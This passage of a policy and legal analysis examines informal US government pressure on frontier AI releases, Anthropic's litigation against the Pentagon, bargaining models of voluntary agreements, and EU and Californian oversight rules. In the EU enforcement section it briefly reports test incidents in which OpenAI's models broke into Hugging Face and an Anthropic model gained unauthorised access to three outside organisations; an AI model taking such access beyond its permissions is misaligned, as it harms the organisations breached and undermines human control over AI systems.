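OpenAI would be in a better position than the plaintiffs in *Murthy*, because it publicly attributed the limits to the government's request. A business left off the list of early customers would have more trouble, because it would have to show that an official had excluded it, when OpenAI might have preferred other customers.

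The timing would also help OpenAI. A request to delay a launch is more likely to seem like a threat when the government has just forced a competitor to switch off its model, and the *Vullo* factors let a court consider that. But knowing that the government can act is not quite the same as being threatened with action. If it were, every request from a regulator would be coercive. A court would want evidence that officials had connected the two cases, or at least that they knew OpenAI had connected them.

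The purpose of the request is probably a bigger obstacle. Vullo allegedly wanted to weaken a group because of its views on guns. Nothing public suggests that the White House disliked an opinion held by OpenAI or found in GPT-5.6's answers. The company would have to argue that the release was speech and that delaying it suppressed that speech, an argument that depends on the unsettled questions about models and their answers.

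An APA claim looks even weaker. The request had no known legal consequences, and *Center for Auto Safety* suggests that OpenAI's compliance would not create any. Officials could also describe the request as one step in a continuing discussion rather than a finished decision. Unlike Hegseth's post, the request had no published text commanding anything. A court would first have to decide whether the White House offices count as agencies under the APA, since the act doesn't cover the president or staff who only advise him. The Commerce Department clearly is an agency, but if it was behind the request, it might argue that the export control statute shields it from APA review.

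On the public evidence, OpenAI would therefore probably lose on both theories. That could change if an official had written in an email that Commerce would impose a licence requirement unless OpenAI limited the launch. The email would give the company direct evidence of a threat and a better argument that the decision had legal consequences. OpenAI would still have to persuade the court that the request restrained speech or was final action by an agency subject to the APA.

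### Why companies rarely sue

In all three Supreme Court cases on coercion, someone other than the company under pressure brought the lawsuit. Publishers sued over the Rhode Island notices sent to a distributor, the NRA sued over pressure on its insurers, and social media users sued over pressure on the platforms. In June 2026, a customer of Anthropic also challenged the export controls on Fable 5, while Anthropic stayed out of the case.

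The company that receives a government request has the best evidence of what the official said. It also has the most to lose by using that evidence, because the same officials will probably deal with its next model, its government contracts and its export licences. A court can strike down one restriction, but the officials may be no friendlier to the company afterwards. Third parties have less reason to avoid offending officials, but they usually lack the evidence.

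A lawsuit may also come too late to help. The limits on GPT-5.6 lasted 13 days, less time than a court normally takes to decide even a fairly simple dispute. Once they ended, OpenAI could have asked for an injunction only if it expected similar treatment again. It would also have struggled to win damages from the officials personally. After the Supreme Court revived the NRA's case, an appeals court dismissed the claim against Vullo in 2025 because of qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless earlier cases had clearly established that their conduct was unlawful.

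Large developers may also have reasons to like informal arrangements. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that the executive order lets leading companies help decide who gets early access to advanced models, which would strengthen their position against smaller competitors. It adds that companies confident of their influence in the White House may gain more from shaping how officials use their discretion than from comprehensive federal regulation. That is harder to believe of Anthropic, which lost both of its best models for 18 days under such discretion. But companies that benefit from an arrangement have little reason to challenge its legality in court, which could explain some of the industry's patience.

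### Anthropic against the Pentagon

Anthropic sued the government in March 2026, after the Pentagon punished it for refusing a demand. The company had let the military use its Claude models for many purposes but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave it three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the department's partners, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

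Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth announced the label and the ban on doing business with Anthropic. As Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, the Pentagon relied on two statutes for the label. A label under one of them can be challenged in an ordinary trial court, so Anthropic sued over it in San Francisco. It challenged the label under the other statute directly in the appeals court in Washington. The two courts reached opposite conclusions about the government's motives.

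#### The San Francisco ruling

Retaliation differs from the coercion in *Vullo* because the government punishes the speaker directly for past speech. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California required Anthropic to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government could then defend itself by proving that it would have done the same without the speech.

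The government argued that the dispute was about a contract and involved no speech. Lin disagreed because Anthropic had publicly explained its limits and contributed to a debate about military AI. She cited *Vullo* among other cases. She did not have to decide whether Claude or its safeguards are speech.

Anthropic had unusually good evidence of the government's motive. Hegseth accused it of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric" in a post, and the Pentagon complained in its risk memo of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The Pentagon had used Claude under similar restrictions for two years without raising supply chain concerns. The day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk, the official who wrote the memo emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

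On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on retaliation and most of its other claims. She found that the label didn't fit the statute, which concerns sabotage by an adversary, and that Hegseth had not properly considered less drastic measures. She also found that the government had violated due process by not giving Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before it acted, since it had shown no urgency. A developer facing a sudden export control letter could try a similar due process argument, because constitutional claims survive the export statute's limits on judicial review. The government would presumably reply that it needs to act urgently when a dangerous model is already in public use.

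#### The Washington ruling

The appeals court in Washington had been less sympathetic from the start. In April it refused to suspend the designation, calling the legal questions "novel and difficult" (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a contained financial risk to one company against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during a war.

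On 25 September, the court upheld the designation by two votes to one, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as concluding that the Pentagon "had ample support" for finding that continued use of Claude posed a security risk. Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority also rejected the retaliation claim. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail.

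The different statutes explain part of the disagreement, but the judges also saw Anthropic's refusal differently. Lin thought the contract terms did not adequately explain such a severe response, and concluded that the Pentagon was punishing the company for criticising it in public. The majority in Washington thought the restrictions themselves could justify excluding Claude. If a court accepts a company's refusal as evidence of a security risk, the company will find it much harder to prove that officials punished it for explaining why it refused.

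The Pentagon was also a customer, and governments have more freedom to choose their suppliers than to restrict what a company sells to the public. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude, but held that it went far beyond that by trying to cut Anthropic off from its other customers. The Washington ruling therefore may not protect officials who restrict a public release because a developer refused a request.

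On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse wrote that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

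## When does a voluntary arrangement function as regulation?

OpenAI held back GPT-5.6, although it would probably have struggled to persuade a court that the White House had ordered it to. An arrangement can change what companies do without counting as coercion in law or giving them grounds to sue. Scholars of regulation therefore often define it by its function. On this view, an arrangement regulates behaviour if it includes a standard, a way of checking behaviour against it, and a means of changing behaviour that falls short.

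A speed limit is a simple example. The limit is the standard, cameras check drivers' speed, and the prospect of a fine gets most drivers to slow down. But regulation in this sense doesn't need a statute. A supermarket chain regulates the farms that supply it if it sets hygiene rules, inspects the farms and stops buying from those that fail.

A farm might be glad to join such a scheme, so an arrangement can be both voluntary and regulatory. Whether an arrangement amounts to de facto licensing is a narrower question. Under de facto licensing, no law forbids an activity, but companies still wait for permission because going ahead without it would harm them too much. Deciding whether an arrangement fits that description requires knowing why companies agree to it.

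### Agreements made under threat

Economists have studied this problem in environmental policy, where regulators often make voluntary agreements with polluters. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) models a regulator who offers a company a deal while both know that the legislature may pass a law if they fail to agree. Segerson and Miceli also published a journal article on such agreements, *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998).

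With a single company, they found that some deal always leaves both sides better off. The company generally agrees to cut more pollution when the law is more likely, and if the law is likely enough, the deal can, but doesn't always, achieve as much as an ideal law would. A deal is harder to reach with several companies, because each may hope that the others will do enough to prevent the law.

Political scientists call the possibility of state intervention behind a voluntary arrangement the "shadow of hierarchy". Héritier, in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, studied environmental self-regulation in two European industries and found that the threat of legislation made companies willing to regulate themselves. Once the companies had averted legislation, officials had only weak control over whether they kept their promises. The two industries then performed differently because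 they faced different market incentives.

The American commitments of 2023 had the same weakness. The White House presented them as a step towards binding rules, but that prospect faded after President Trump took office in 2025. Anthropic's commitments of June 2026 are different because the threat that produced them continued after the agreement. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that breaking them could bring back the licence requirement.

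In their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite described how a regulator might use such threats. In their "enforcement pyramid", the regulator begins with persuasion. If a company doesn't cooperate, the regulator moves up through warnings and fines to criminal penalties, and finally revokes the company's licence. When the company cooperates, the regulator moves back down. Most cases should stay near the bottom, because companies know the regulator can go further.

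The American arrangement gives officials few options between advising a developer and stopping a model. CAISI can test a model and give advice, and the Commerce Department can send a letter like the one that stopped Fable 5. In June, officials went from phone calls to that letter within a day. The request to OpenAI was a milder step, but no published document explains when officials will make such a request and when they will go further. With so few options, officials may ignore a small problem and overreact to a larger one, and developers can't easily predict how officials will respond.

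### Wu's defence of threats

Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia University, argued in *Agency Threats* (2011) that threats by government agencies can be better than formal rules when an industry is changing fast and the facts are unclear. Officials who write a rule too early may base it on poor information and be stuck with it for years, but if they do nothing, the public has no say in a critical period of the industry's development. Wu thought informal methods were much harder to justify in a settled industry.

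One of Wu's examples began with a 2004 speech by Michael Powell, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Powell told internet providers to respect four "Internet Freedoms", including customers' right to use the applications they chose. The FCC then investigated Madison River, a small telephone company that was allegedly blocking internet calls. Madison River paid $15,000 to settle, without admitting wrongdoing or accepting that the FCC had authority over the matter.

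Brito (2014) pointed out in *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law* that courts later repeatedly found that the FCC lacked the power to impose such rules. The threat worked despite its weak legal basis because settling was cheaper for Madison River than challenging it in court. Anthropic's settlement over Fable 5 likewise left Commerce's legal theory untested.

Brito also objected that Wu offers a false choice between rules, threats and inaction. An agency that lacks facts can investigate, hold workshops, or begin writing a rule and stop if the rule proves unnecessary. In an emergency, the law lets it issue a rule faster than usual. Officials who know too little to write a good rule may also know too little to make a sensible threat. In 2010, for example, the Federal Trade Commission sent 78 retailers a letter warning them against selling rayon clothes labelled as bamboo. Brito saw nothing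 in the letter to show that the agency had evidence that those retailers had mislabelled clothes. Wu considered private threats especially useful when an agency doesn't know the facts, because a letter can stop the activity anyway.

In June 2026, frontier AI met Wu's conditions about as well as any industry could. Officials had a new executive order, no finished benchmark and a public model whose dangers were in dispute. His argument became weaker in August, when officials had a finished framework and could have published the parts that weren't sensitive. Because models change every few months, officials could also use his argument indefinitely, saying each time that the facts are still too unclear for rules.

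Wu and later writers disagree about what counts as a threat. Wu requires an official to give at least some warning that the agency will act. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls, came close to such a warning in July when he told Congress that developers had seen the "tools at our disposal". Álvarez Ugarte's *Ruling by bullying* (2026) uses a broader definition, under which an official with power over a company makes a threat by suggesting that it change its behaviour, even without mentioning a consequence. The request to OpenAI would be a threat under this definition, but whether it would be one under Wu's depends on its wording, which nobody has published.

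### The price of saying no

The bargaining in these theories can be reduced to a simple condition. Suppose officials ask Larkfield, the imaginary developer from earlier sections, to delay the launch of its model Heron. If Larkfield agrees, it bears the cost of the delay, *C*, but gets some benefit, *B*, such as free testing by government experts. If it refuses, it faces a probability *p* of a penalty that would cost it *L*. Larkfield will agree if

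*C* − *B* ≤ *p* × *L*

In words, what a company loses by agreeing, minus any benefit from cooperating, must be no more than the probability of the penalty times the loss it would cause. Strictly, *p* is how much refusing raises the probability of the penalty, because officials might also penalise a company that agreed.

Suppose officials want a 12-day delay, and each day costs Larkfield $4 million in postponed sales. Agreeing would cost Larkfield $48 million, or $36 million after subtracting the $12 million it thinks the government's testing is worth. If it refuses, officials might force it to shut Heron down for 18 days after launch. Each day of the shutdown would cost $10 million, more than a day of delay, because customers would already depend on Heron. Larkfield would also lose $60 million from customers who never come back, bringing the total cost of the shutdown to $240 million.

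Larkfield should agree if it thinks the chance of a shutdown is at least 15%, since 15% of $240 million is $36 million. It could be 80% sure officials are bluffing and still do as they asked. The same figures give the longest delay it would accept.

| Larkfield's estimate of the chance of a shutdown | Longest delay it would accept |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3 days |
| 5% | 6 days |
| 15% | 12 days |
| 25% | 18 days |
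| 50% | 33 days |

Officials can obtain more through a voluntary agreement when a penalty is more likely, as in Segerson and Miceli's model. With no threat (the first row), Larkfield would still accept three days because the testing is worth that much to it.

Larkfield's decision depends only on its own estimate of the risk. If officials shut down a competitor's model, Larkfield might raise its estimate from 5% to 25% and accept a delay three times as long, even though officials had sent it nothing. Secret rules make the risk harder to estimate. A company that couldn't survive a loss of $240 million would probably agree even if it estimated the risk at much less than 15%.

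Using their power also has downsides for officials, as it did when they stopped Fable 5. If Larkfield believed that they regretted that decision and wouldn't repeat it, the threat would be much weaker.

Quick access to a court would reduce the pressure too. If a judge could lift the shutdown after three days, before customers left for good, the penalty would fall to $30 million. At a 25% risk, Larkfield would then accept a delay of about 5 days instead of 18.

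The threat to Larkfield also differs from the one Segerson and Miceli studied, because a new law would apply to the whole industry, while Commerce's letter named one company. Larkfield can't rely on its competitors' cooperation to protect it from such a letter. A threat aimed at one company therefore removes the incentive to free-ride, but it also lets officials treat similar companies differently.

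The condition leaves out the long relationship between a developer and the government. Larkfield might accept a bad deal to keep officials friendly for its next launch, or reject a tolerable one because it expects them to ask for more next time.

### Five questions to ask of an arrangement

The condition can't be applied directly to real cases, because companies don't publish their estimates of what officials might do. But it suggests what to look for:

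1. **Can a company refuse at a cost it can bear?** A legal right to refuse is worth little if using it could cost more than the company can afford to lose.
2. **Who sets the standard?** It matters whether the company, the industry or an official decides what is good enough, and whether the company knows the standard in advance.
3. **Does it apply to every comparable developer?** A general standard is harder to use against a company that officials dislike.
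4. **Does the release wait for an official's consent?** Testing that runs alongside a launch plan is different from testing that has to end in a yes.
5. **Can the company challenge a decision?** A quick and realistic appeal lowers the cost of refusing.

If a company can't realistically refuse and has to wait for the government's consent, the arrangement works like a licence, even if officials call it voluntary. An informal arrangement can restrict a company as much as a licensing law does while protecting it less, because a licensing law normally has published criteria that apply to everyone and a way to appeal.

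| Arrangement | Refusal at bearable cost? | Who sets the standard? | Applies to all? | Release waits for consent? | Open to challenge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments of 2023 | Yes | The White House and the companies, which judged their own results | Only to companies that signed | No | Officials made no decisions to challenge |
| CAISI agreements | Yes at first, less clearly since spring 2026 | CAISI tests, but the company decides what to fix | Only to companies that signed | No known requirement | No known procedure |
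| GPT-5.6 | Doubtful, two weeks after the Fable 5 shutdown | White House officials, with no published standard | No, one company | Yes according to press accounts, no according to the White House | Very difficult, with no published decision |
| Fable 5 | No, because of civil and criminal penalties | The Commerce Department, with no published standard | No, one company | Yes, for its return | Only on narrow grounds |
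| August framework | Unclear, with no stated penalty | The NSA's director sets the threshold for coverage, and the criteria for approval are unknown | Closed models only | Unclear | No known procedure |

The commitments of 2023 were the least like regulation, because they had a rough standard but no agreed checker and no penalty.

The agreements with CAISI provided much better checking, but they had no known passing standard. By May 2026, leading companies were cooperating with officials partly to avoid more draconian measures. An agreement can become less voluntary without any change to its wording, because the consequences of refusing depend on what officials might do instead.

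GPT-5.6 is the best example of de facto licensing. No rule barred OpenAI from launching the model, but the company waited. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes a post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited preview "bad news" and wrote that the company had been planning an open launch. The post is good evidence that the government's request changed what OpenAI did, but it doesn't show why the company agreed. OpenAI might have feared receiving a letter like Anthropic's, wanted good relations with the government, or both.

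The term "de facto" is slightly misleading for Fable 5, because Lutnick's letter imposed an actual licence requirement, though only for foreign users. The model then became available again through negotiation rather than a licence. Commerce could put strong pressure on Anthropic to change its behaviour, but the public never learned what standard the company had to meet.

The August framework is the hardest to classify because the public doesn't know what result officials require from a review or what they would do if a developer ignored an unfavourable result. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, on 3 August, the White House would not disclose when companies would start using the framework.

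The text may not have been settled. Gao's *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that companies at the next day's White House meeting were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to work out details. The White House had also not put one department or official in charge of dealing with the industry. A developer that wanted to know what would happen if it refused would have had to guess how several officials might react.

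### Is this de facto licensing?

In an analysis for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, Adam Conner argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only" because the administration now decides what standards frontier models must meet, who gets them early and when the public can have them. In Conner's view, the administration's steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. After the restrictions on Fable 5, every developer has to consider that the government might restrict its next model too.

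Conner is mainly worried about abuse. In one hypothetical case, officials secretly give the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the Democrats. In another, a president holds back one company's model while allowing the release of a competitor's model in which his family has invested. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar, but objects to the lack of rules and outside control.

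The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours rapid technological progress, published a similar criticism in *What Should Be Done* (2026). The writer called the arrangement a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" and claimed to have predicted this when Trump signed the executive order. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, the writer was Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI. The criticism therefore does not come only from the president's political opponents.

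Ball predicted the outcome correctly, but the events don't quite show that the order itself created a licence. Lutnick stopped Fable 5 under export law, which he could have tried to use without the order. The two measures were still connected in practice, because officials had reportedly told Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the order's first test case.

Ball also complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. If that is true, the arrangement looks less like a licensing system, because regulation in the functional sense needs a standard, but it is also worse for developers, who have no standard to work towards.

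Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, takes a position close to Conner's. She told Yicai that the White House was running a "soft compliance system". Companies could call their participation voluntary, she said, but could not really refuse once the White House decided that a model was a security risk. This leaves open the possibility that a developer of a less worrying model could refuse.

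To argue that the system is voluntary, the administration cites its order, which disclaims any licensing requirement, and denies that OpenAI needed permission. It can also point to the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed after a meeting with Trump. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes a four-point plan focused on independent audits and strong internal controls, and says the United States is keeping to self-regulation. The libertarian Cato Institute welcomed the commitment. Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considered it in many ways a positive step towards an industry standard, but one that left other questions unanswered.

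Breaking a "morally binding" promise carries no legal penalty, so the Joint Commitment looks more like the 2023 pledges than the treatment of Fable 5. But it didn't replace the government's other powers, so a company could sign it freely and still feel unable to launch a model that officials wanted to delay.

Some industry advisers accept the administration's description of the order as voluntary but doubt that it will stay that way. Ropes & Gray called the order explicitly voluntary and warned that frameworks with many participants tend to "harden into de facto standards of care". This could happen without a threat from the government. If most developers submitted their models for review, a customer or an insurer might ask why Larkfield had not, and after an accident a court might ask too. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) focuses more on the government's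 response, noting that developers seem free to release a model over officials' objections but know that doing so might hurt them legally and financially.

Others see a series of improvised decisions. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) used the term "shadow AI policy" for case-by-case interventions that have few published standards and force companies to deal with personalities as much as policy. Mowshowitz wrote of an "ad hoc licensing regime" and expected the White House to allow the blocked models after some delay, because continuing to block them would hurt the White House too much. Within days, it had allowed both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6.

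The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that the order rules out a licensing agency for now but builds the "scaffolding" for one by creating a government test of whether a model has become dangerous. This is partly right. A mandatory system would need such a test to decide which models to examine, but it would also need a test of safeguards, which the order doesn't provide.

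These readings describe different periods, so they conflict less than they appear to. In June and July, officials improvised two restrictions, and at least one company waited for consent that no law required. It is less certain that this became a lasting system. Anthropic later limited Mythos 5.1 to American organisations although no known order required it, and an unnamed official spoke of a policy for every new frontier model. Both suggest that developers had learned to follow a pattern.

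The best evidence of whether the United States has de facto licensing would be how officials responded if a developer released a covered model without a review. Export controls would be strong evidence that it does, and inaction would be strong evidence that it does not. No such case is publicly known, which could mean that developers are afraid to refuse a review or that they have little reason to.

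### When companies want to be reviewed

A company may agree to a review because it expects to gain from it, so agreement alone doesn't prove coercion. Delmas and Terlaak explain in *A Framework for Analyzing Environmental Voluntary Agreements* that companies use voluntary environmental agreements to reduce their regulatory burden, develop new skills before their competitors and show customers that they behave responsibly.

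Frontier developers can gain in similar ways. Government testers gave Anthropic expert criticism of its safeguards, and the company later publicly quoted CAISI's favourable opinion of them. A good relationship with officials may also help a developer win government contracts. Just Security argues that leading companies can also gain legitimacy from the state. It cites the law firm A&O Shearman, which advised companies to approach agencies "proactively" if they wanted to become trusted partners. An OpenAI executive told Politico that the company planned to push for mandatory evaluations, so it evidently didn't regard all government testing as a burden.

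This objection works well for the early CAISI agreements, which developers could decline without any visible penalty. Under the bargaining condition, OpenAI and Anthropic probably gained more than they gave up, so they would have agreed without a threat.

It works less well for GPT-5.6. OpenAI wrote that it accepted the limits because they offered the best path to a wider release. But it had already planned a wider release before officials asked it to wait. If the main benefit of cooperating is that officials will stop holding up the release, that benefit is better understood as relief from a penalty. Whether an offer is a reward or a threat depends on what the company could have done if the government had never approached it.

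Rewards in environmental programmes are often easier to identify. Innes and Sam (2008) describe an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) programme that offered participants less frequent reporting, more flexible air permits and faster reviews of water permits. A factory that declined kept its ordinary permits and reporting duties and gave up only the chance of these benefits.

Government contracts are harder to classify. The government can normally choose its suppliers, and a developer that has never had a contract isn't entitled to one. But in its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon also tried to stop its contractors from doing business with the company. A developer that cooperates to avoid that treatment is protecting its business with other companies as well as competing for a government contract.

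A company may also agree because of a benefit and a threat combined. Suppose Larkfield valued the government's testing at $36 million instead of $12 million. The 12-day delay would still cost it $48 million, so the testing alone wouldn't persuade it, but a 5% chance of a shutdown would make up the difference. Officials would need only a slight threat, and Larkfield could truthfully say it found the testing valuable. Someone who knew only that Larkfield had agreed couldn't tell how much the threat had mattered.

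Officials could make it easier to judge whether an arrangement is voluntary by promising not to penalise companies that refuse. Innes and Sam quote the terms of another voluntary programme, which promised that participation would be "enforcement neutral", meaning that companies would get no special scrutiny for declining and no relief from normal enforcement for joining. If companies trusted such a promise and still joined, outsiders could reasonably conclude that they expected to benefit.

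The White House has said its testing is voluntary, but it has published no similar promise about export controls. Kessler's remark to Congress about his bureau's tools suggested the opposite.

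## How do the European Union, China, the United Kingdom and US states draw the line?

Only China makes developers wait for officials before they open an AI service to the public, although its written rules describe this step as a filing rather than a permit. The European Union, California and New York impose legal duties on developers but let each company decide most of its own safeguards. Britain tests models but has no statute governing the tests.

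### The EU's duties and its voluntary code

The EU's AI Act has a category for the most capable systems, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A model belongs to it if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of the figure in Biden's order, or if the European Commission, the EU's executive, designates it. Article 55, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, gives developers of these models four duties:

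- evaluate the model, including by attacking it;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks;
- report serious incidents to the authorities "without undue delay";
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attack.

Developers must also notify the Commission that they have such a model, but they don't need its permission to release one. The Act sets no limit on jailbreaks and doesn't specify what share of harmful requests a classifier must block. The think tank CSIS says in *Toward a Federal Framework* that the four duties are broadly worded and give no details of how to comply.

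Those details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Developers must meet the Act's duties, but they may choose whether to show that they do by signing the Code and relying on it, or in another way. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign.

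Developers that refuse to sign face a modest disadvantage. In its guidelines, the Commission promises signatories more trust and tells other developers to expect more requests for information, as Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* This is the opposite of the "enforcement neutral" promise in the American environmental programme described in the previous section.

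Suppose Larkfield, the imaginary developer, signs the Code and wants to release Heron in Europe. It would go through four main steps:

1. Larkfield writes a safety framework, in which it defines levels of risk and decides which of them it will accept.
2. It tests Heron and brings in outside evaluators, unless Heron is similar to a model already shown to be safe or Larkfield can't find suitable evaluators.
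3. It compares the remaining risk with its own criteria, and holds Heron back if the risk is too high.
4. It sends a report on the model and its safeguards to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, normally by the day of the launch.

The AI Office can read the report and object, but Larkfield doesn't have to wait for an answer. The second step was the most disputed. Companies complained that it went beyond the Act. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who chaired the group drafting those measures, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework".

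### The power to recall a model

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents under Article 91, evaluate a model under Article 92 and, if it finds a problem, request changes under Article 93. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers also risk fines for giving misleading answers or refusing access to their models, as the German site KIberblick notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

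Article 93 lets the Commission "request" three kinds of measure, but a company that ignores the request can be liable for a fine, so the word means something very different from what it meant when the White House asked OpenAI to wait. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may ask a developer to:

- comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation and copyright;
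- mitigate a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk in the EU;
- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

The wording is a little odd in that the Commission can demand a better classifier only if an evaluation has raised serious concern, but can demand that a company withdraw the whole model if it merely finds this "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably still expect strong evidence for a withdrawal, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate.

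Before requesting anything, the AI Office may start a "structured dialogue". If the developer of a systemic-risk model offers commitments during the dialogue, the Commission can make them legally binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle a case by promising to change their behaviour.

Commitments under Article 93 could look much like Anthropic's settlement with the Commerce Department, but EU law provides a basis for making them binding, and a company can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts. The Commission's rules of procedure, *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), allow it to reopen a closed case if a company breaks binding commitments. The commitments could still be as vague as Anthropic's promise to be "proactive", since Article 93 doesn't require deadlines or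 measurable targets.

The same regulation lets the Commission order urgent interim measures before opening formal proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage and the company appears to have infringed the Act. These measures can include keeping a model off the market, and the Commission could use them against a model that hasn't been released to the public. However, Article 93 doesn't mention interim orders, so a company might argue that the Commission can't create this power through a procedural regulation. The regulation gives companies at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings before a fine, but it doesn't guarantee them that time before interim measures.

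Officials can also inspect models much more closely than under the American agreements that are public. The Commission may demand access to a model's weights and source code, and any level of access that the developer's own employees have. It may also require the developer to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators did.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The Commission's published text, consolidated on 27 July, shows no change to Article 93.

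### The first four months of enforcement

On 24 August, the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, asking developers of systemic-risk models about their duties under Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

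On 11 September, after a series of incidents with AI agents, the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. In the most prominent incident, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. An Anthropic model had also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Euronews report that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient. The AI Office then sent both companies formal requests.

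In November, the Commission asked for more information, including the number of incidents and how the companies had changed their safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). By early December it was assessing the replies, and formal investigations could open that month (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). None of these reports describes a restriction, a recall or a binding commitment under Article 93.

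The two companies have a possible defence, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release and both incidents happened during tests. If the exemption applies, the Commission can't punish a developer for failing to contain a model until the developer puts it on the market, which may be after the most dangerous period. The Commission could reasonably reply that Article 55 requires developers to mitigate risks that may stem from "the development" of a systemic-risk model as well as from its release and use. But that argument is stronger for a model already on the market than for one still in the laboratory.

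The Commission also has few people to check what companies tell it. An official told Soares in July that 38 of the AI Office's 145 staff worked on AI safety. In an open letter to EU leaders, three civil society groups and several researchers warned that the most demanding obligations depend on developers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify them. Using the stronger powers could also provoke a political backlash. When the EU announced an €890 million fine against Google under another law, Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies.

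The Commission could cite these powers before it had used them. In spring 2026 it had no right to examine Anthropic's Mythos model, and The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* noted that regulators depended on companies volunteering access. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* quotes Regnier's response that once the powers started in August, "we will ensure to receive, if needed, (Mythos) access". By 10 September, the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The new powers may have had little to do with the testing, because Anthropic had already offered the agency access to Mythos before August.

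### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company assesses catastrophic risks, what safeguards it applies and how it uses outside evaluators, if it uses any, but the company decides each of these for itself.

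The full duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon. When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report summarising its risk assessments. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

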